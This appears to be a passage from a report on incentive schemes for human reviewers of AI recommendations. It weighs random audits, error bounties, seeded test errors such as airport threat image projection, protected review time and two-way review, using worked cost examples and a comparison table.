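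An accuracy bonus mostly pays reviewers for confirming recommendations that were right anyway. The employer could instead pay only for errors that reviewers catch and somebody else verifies. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, audits cover 5% of decisions, S is $1, a check costs 5 cents and there is no confirmation bonus, checking pays when

0.04 × (0.05 × $1 + reward) > $0.05.

The reward must therefore exceed $1.20 per error. With 40 errors in 1,000 cases, that comes to about $48, on top of up to $50 for the existing accuracy pay. For accuracy pay alone to make checking worthwhile, S would have to exceed $25. If S were paid entirely as a reward for right answers, the total would be about $1,250.

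The calculation assumes that a reviewer who doesn't check confirms everything. But a reviewer could also override everything without checking and leave someone else to find the 40 real errors. In this example, that would earn the reviewer slightly more than checking, however large the reward, because checking costs 5 cents per case, while wrong overrides would lose the reviewer an average of 4.8 cents per case. The employer would then have to verify all 1,000 cases.

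Charging reviewers for each override that proves wrong would prevent blind overriding. Even a one-cent charge would make checking the better choice, but reviewers would still gain by overriding any recommendation with at least about a 5% chance of being wrong. A 30-cent charge raises that threshold to about 22%, and a charge equal to the reward raises it to 50%. A hospital might prefer a lower threshold if missing an error is much worse than verifying a few false alarms.

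Rewarding caught errors also gives reviewers a reason to want more of them. Someone who controls the system's input data, like the European loan officers, could enter a wrong figure, let the AI make a mistake and collect the reward for catching it. Reviewers would also have less reason to tell the developers about recurring errors. No experiment seems to have tested such a reward with people who review AI recommendations.

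### Seeded errors

Yin, Su and Li propose that employers deliberately make the AI give a wrong answer in a small, random share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. Workers' incentive to check then depends on how often these errors are planted, regardless of the AI's own error rate.

Take the same setting again, with an AI that is wrong in 4% of cases, 5% of ordinary decisions audited, S at $1 and checks that cost 5 cents. If 5% of all cases are seeded errors and the employer scores every one, a check is worth

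0.05 × $1 + 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.05 × $1 = $0.0519.

That is just enough to make checking better than confirming blindly. The next table shows the smallest S that achieves this with and without seeded errors.

| AI's error rate | 5% of decisions audited | The same audits, plus 5% seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $0.91 |
| 4% | $25 | $0.96 |
| 1% | $100 | $0.99 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1.00 |

Seeded errors also make reviewers less likely to confirm real errors for a bonus. In the 4% example, more than half of the wrong recommendations that a reviewer finds are tests. If the reviewer can't tell which, the chance that a wrong confirmation will be scored is about 59% instead of 5%. Confirming a known error would then be profitable only if the confirmation bonus exceeded 59 cents, rather than 5.

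Blind overriding is a problem here too. In Yin, Su and Li's model, a worker who does nothing submits the AI's answer, so the model doesn't cover a reviewer who overrides everything. A reviewer who only has to click "confirm" or "override" could catch every seeded error by always choosing "override". The employer can prevent this by requiring the right answer with each override, or by also scoring reviewers on some recommendations it knows are correct.

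Airports have long used a version of this method, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), many countries require it. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of the images must, under European Union rules, get more training and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

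This shows that an organisation can run such tests routinely, but not that paying bonuses based on the results would work, since the consequence here is retraining. The 88% figure also doesn't measure how many real weapons screeners miss. Projected threats should make misses less likely, because they make targets more common, and Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss targets more often when they are rare. Screeners also get immediate feedback, which most people who review AI recommendations lack.

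The images don't always look real. In the study, 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. The screeners knew that every image was a test, so their ratings don't show how many they would recognise at work. But according to observations by Bassetti, cited in the study, screeners do recognise some tests because they look artificial.

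A seeded error that reviewers recognise without effort gives them no reason to check other cases. If they recognised a third of the seeded errors in the 4% example, the employer would have to seed errors in about 7% of cases instead of about 5%. If they recognised all of them, they could override the AI in those cases and confirm every other recommendation without checking it.

Crowdwork platforms face the same difficulty with "gold" questions, which have known answers and help employers screen workers or decide on bonuses. Workers can learn to recognise these questions when they repeat. Someone who reviews 100 cases a day, including 5 tests, will get through a pool of 50 tests in ten days, and workers who share what they have seen can recognise them sooner. A gold question also can't expose blind agreement if the AI's suggested answer is right.

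Yin, Su and Li suggest two sources of seeded errors. An employer can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce unnatural mistakes. It can also reuse the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but are limited in supply. Past mistakes seem better for reviewing claims or medical cases, because a reviewer may notice an altered answer just because it looks unnatural. The employer must make sure a seeded refusal never reaches a real patient or applicant.

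Scores from a few tests are a poor basis for a reviewer's pay. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough results for a reliable measurement and using a large, representative library of threats. Suppose a reviewer gets ten tests a month and earns a bonus for passing nine. Someone who catches 88% of errors in the long run would miss the bonus about a third of the time, while someone who catches 70% would earn it about 15% of the time. Paying for each test passed avoids the threshold, though luck would still affect a single month's pay.

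Seeding uses up reviewers' time, since 5% of reviews produce no useful decision. It also makes the AI look less accurate than it is. In the 4% example, reviewers would see errors in nearly 9% of cases, which could lead them to reject more correct recommendations.

### Flat pay with protected time

With an hourly wage, reviewers no longer have to give up piece-rate earnings to check a case, which removes one reason not to check, provided nobody imposes a quota instead. Checking is still tedious, but if that tedium is equivalent to losing one cent per check rather than five, seeding less than 1% of cases is enough to make checking worthwhile in the 4% example. With protected time, managers plan for a realistic number of minutes per case and don't penalise reviewers who use them.

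However, a wage doesn't make reviewers use the time to check. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The flat fee in Gujarat covered the cost of proper measurements, but it was combined with repeat visits from the start.

A longer review also doesn't guarantee more attention. Locking the "confirm" button for two minutes would make reviewers wait, but it wouldn't ensure that they check the recommendation. CASRA's security research newsletter, *Science Security* (2018), reports a study in which airport checkpoint screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Protected time may therefore need to include breaks or other tasks.

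Slower reviewing costs the employer more in wages. At $15 an hour, reviewing 1,000 cases costs about $83 at 20 seconds each and $500 at two minutes each. If the slower reviewers catch 24 of 40 errors and the faster ones catch none, each caught error costs about $17 in extra wages. That is a low price for catching a wrongly refused operation but a high one for catching a mislabelled photograph. Slower reviewers may also overthink and reject good recommendations.

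### Equal effort for confirming and overriding

If overriding takes two minutes longer than confirming, and each minute costs a reviewer 20 cents in earnings, then each override costs the reviewer 40 cents, which has the same effect as a 40-cent bonus for confirming. If S is $1 and one decision in ten is audited, a reviewer who has already noticed an error would lose money by correcting it.

The employer can make overriding quicker or confirming slower. A button could pass a doubtful case to a colleague who has paid time to find the right answer. The employer could also ask for a short reason for every decision. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 960 confirmations would add eight hours of work per 1,000 cases, and hurried reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for a fact from the file, such as the date of the last examination, would make pasting harder.

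The only direct evidence comes from Beck and colleagues, who found that making people type a correction slightly reduced correct overrides and also reduced wrong ones. Making overrides easier is therefore likely to increase both, so it suits work in which missed errors do more harm than wrong overrides. The Polish job centres and Kaiser's clinics suggest that the effect is larger when reviewers who override the AI must also face a supervisor, but neither case separates the supervisor's effect from other factors.

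### A first judgement before the AI's answer appears

Reviewers who must decide before they see the AI's recommendation can't skip the case entirely, and any disagreement is obvious when the recommendation appears. But if the first answer doesn't affect pay, a hurried reviewer can enter anything, look at the recommendation and switch to it. The employer could score a sample of first answers against trusted ones and pay reviewers for accuracy on those first answers.

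A sincere first answer doesn't always protect reviewers against bad advice. Workers in Haduong and Smith's study gave one for every hotel review and still accepted the AI's wrong verdicts, though they had little reason to trust their own judgement.

When an AI is very accurate, rejecting its correct recommendations is a greater danger than accepting its wrong ones. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on yes/no cases, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 224 of 1,000 cases, and the AI would be right in 192 of those. Reviewers who always kept their first answer would correct 32 of the AI's errors but introduce 192 of their own. They need a reason to recheck cases where they disagree with the AI, rather than a bonus for overriding it.

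Working out every case twice also loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. An employer could instead ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases, which would mainly measure how well reviewers do alone. Another option is to ask for one only where the AI is unsure, which would concentrate the effort where it is most likely to change a decision.

### Review that can remove as well as add

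Some review programmes look for mistakes in only one direction, like the insurers' chart reviews that almost always added diagnoses. This can make the overall result worse even if every correction is right. Suppose a set of patient records is missing 40 diagnoses and includes 40 that are wrong. If all the diagnoses are worth the same, the insurer is paid the correct total. If reviewers add the missing diagnoses but leave the wrong ones in, the insurer is overpaid for 40. At $1,700 each, roughly the value of a diabetes diagnosis, that is $68,000 a year.

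To avoid this, an employer would have to ask reviewers to look for both kinds of mistake, pay them the same for finding either and include both in the seeded tests. Managers would also have to stop judging reviewers by the revenue they bring in, since removing a diagnosis loses money. An insurer has little reason to make these changes voluntarily, so a regulator might have to require them. Looking for both kinds of mistake takes longer, and careless removals could hide a real illness from the next doctor.

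One-way review can still make sense when one mistake is much worse than the other. WISeR requires a clinician to review refusals but not approvals, which protects patients from wrong refusals but allows some unnecessary treatment.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it rewards | Likely failure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits with accuracy pay | Decisions that match a trusted answer | Too weak when errors or audits are rare | Fairly good: part of the successful package in Gujarat, but mixed results in experiments with AI advice |
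| Reward for each verified error | Finding real errors | Overriding on slight suspicion, or causing errors in order to find them | Weak: calculation only |
| Seeded errors | Catching errors with known answers | Reviewers recognise the tests | Moderate: sound theory and routine use at airports, but little evidence on tying pay to the results |
| Flat pay with protected time | Nothing directly, but careful work no longer lowers earnings | Reviewers take the time without checking | Moderate: part of the Gujarat package, plus indirect evidence from patent examiners |
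| Equal effort for both decisions | Nothing directly, but overriding no longer costs more | Pasted reasons and more wrong overrides | Limited: one experiment with a small effect, and case evidence |
| First judgement before the AI's answer | Independent work, if the employer scores it | Careless first answers, slow work and stubbornness | Limited: indirect evidence |
| Review in both directions | Removing false entries as well as adding missing ones | Removing valid entries | Weak: cases show the harm of one-way review, but nobody seems to have tested the remedy |
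| Independence bonus where the AI is unsure | Right answers reached without accepting the AI's | Copying the AI's answer to collect the bonus | Limited: one experiment by Holstein and colleagues, with an uncertain gain in accuracy |
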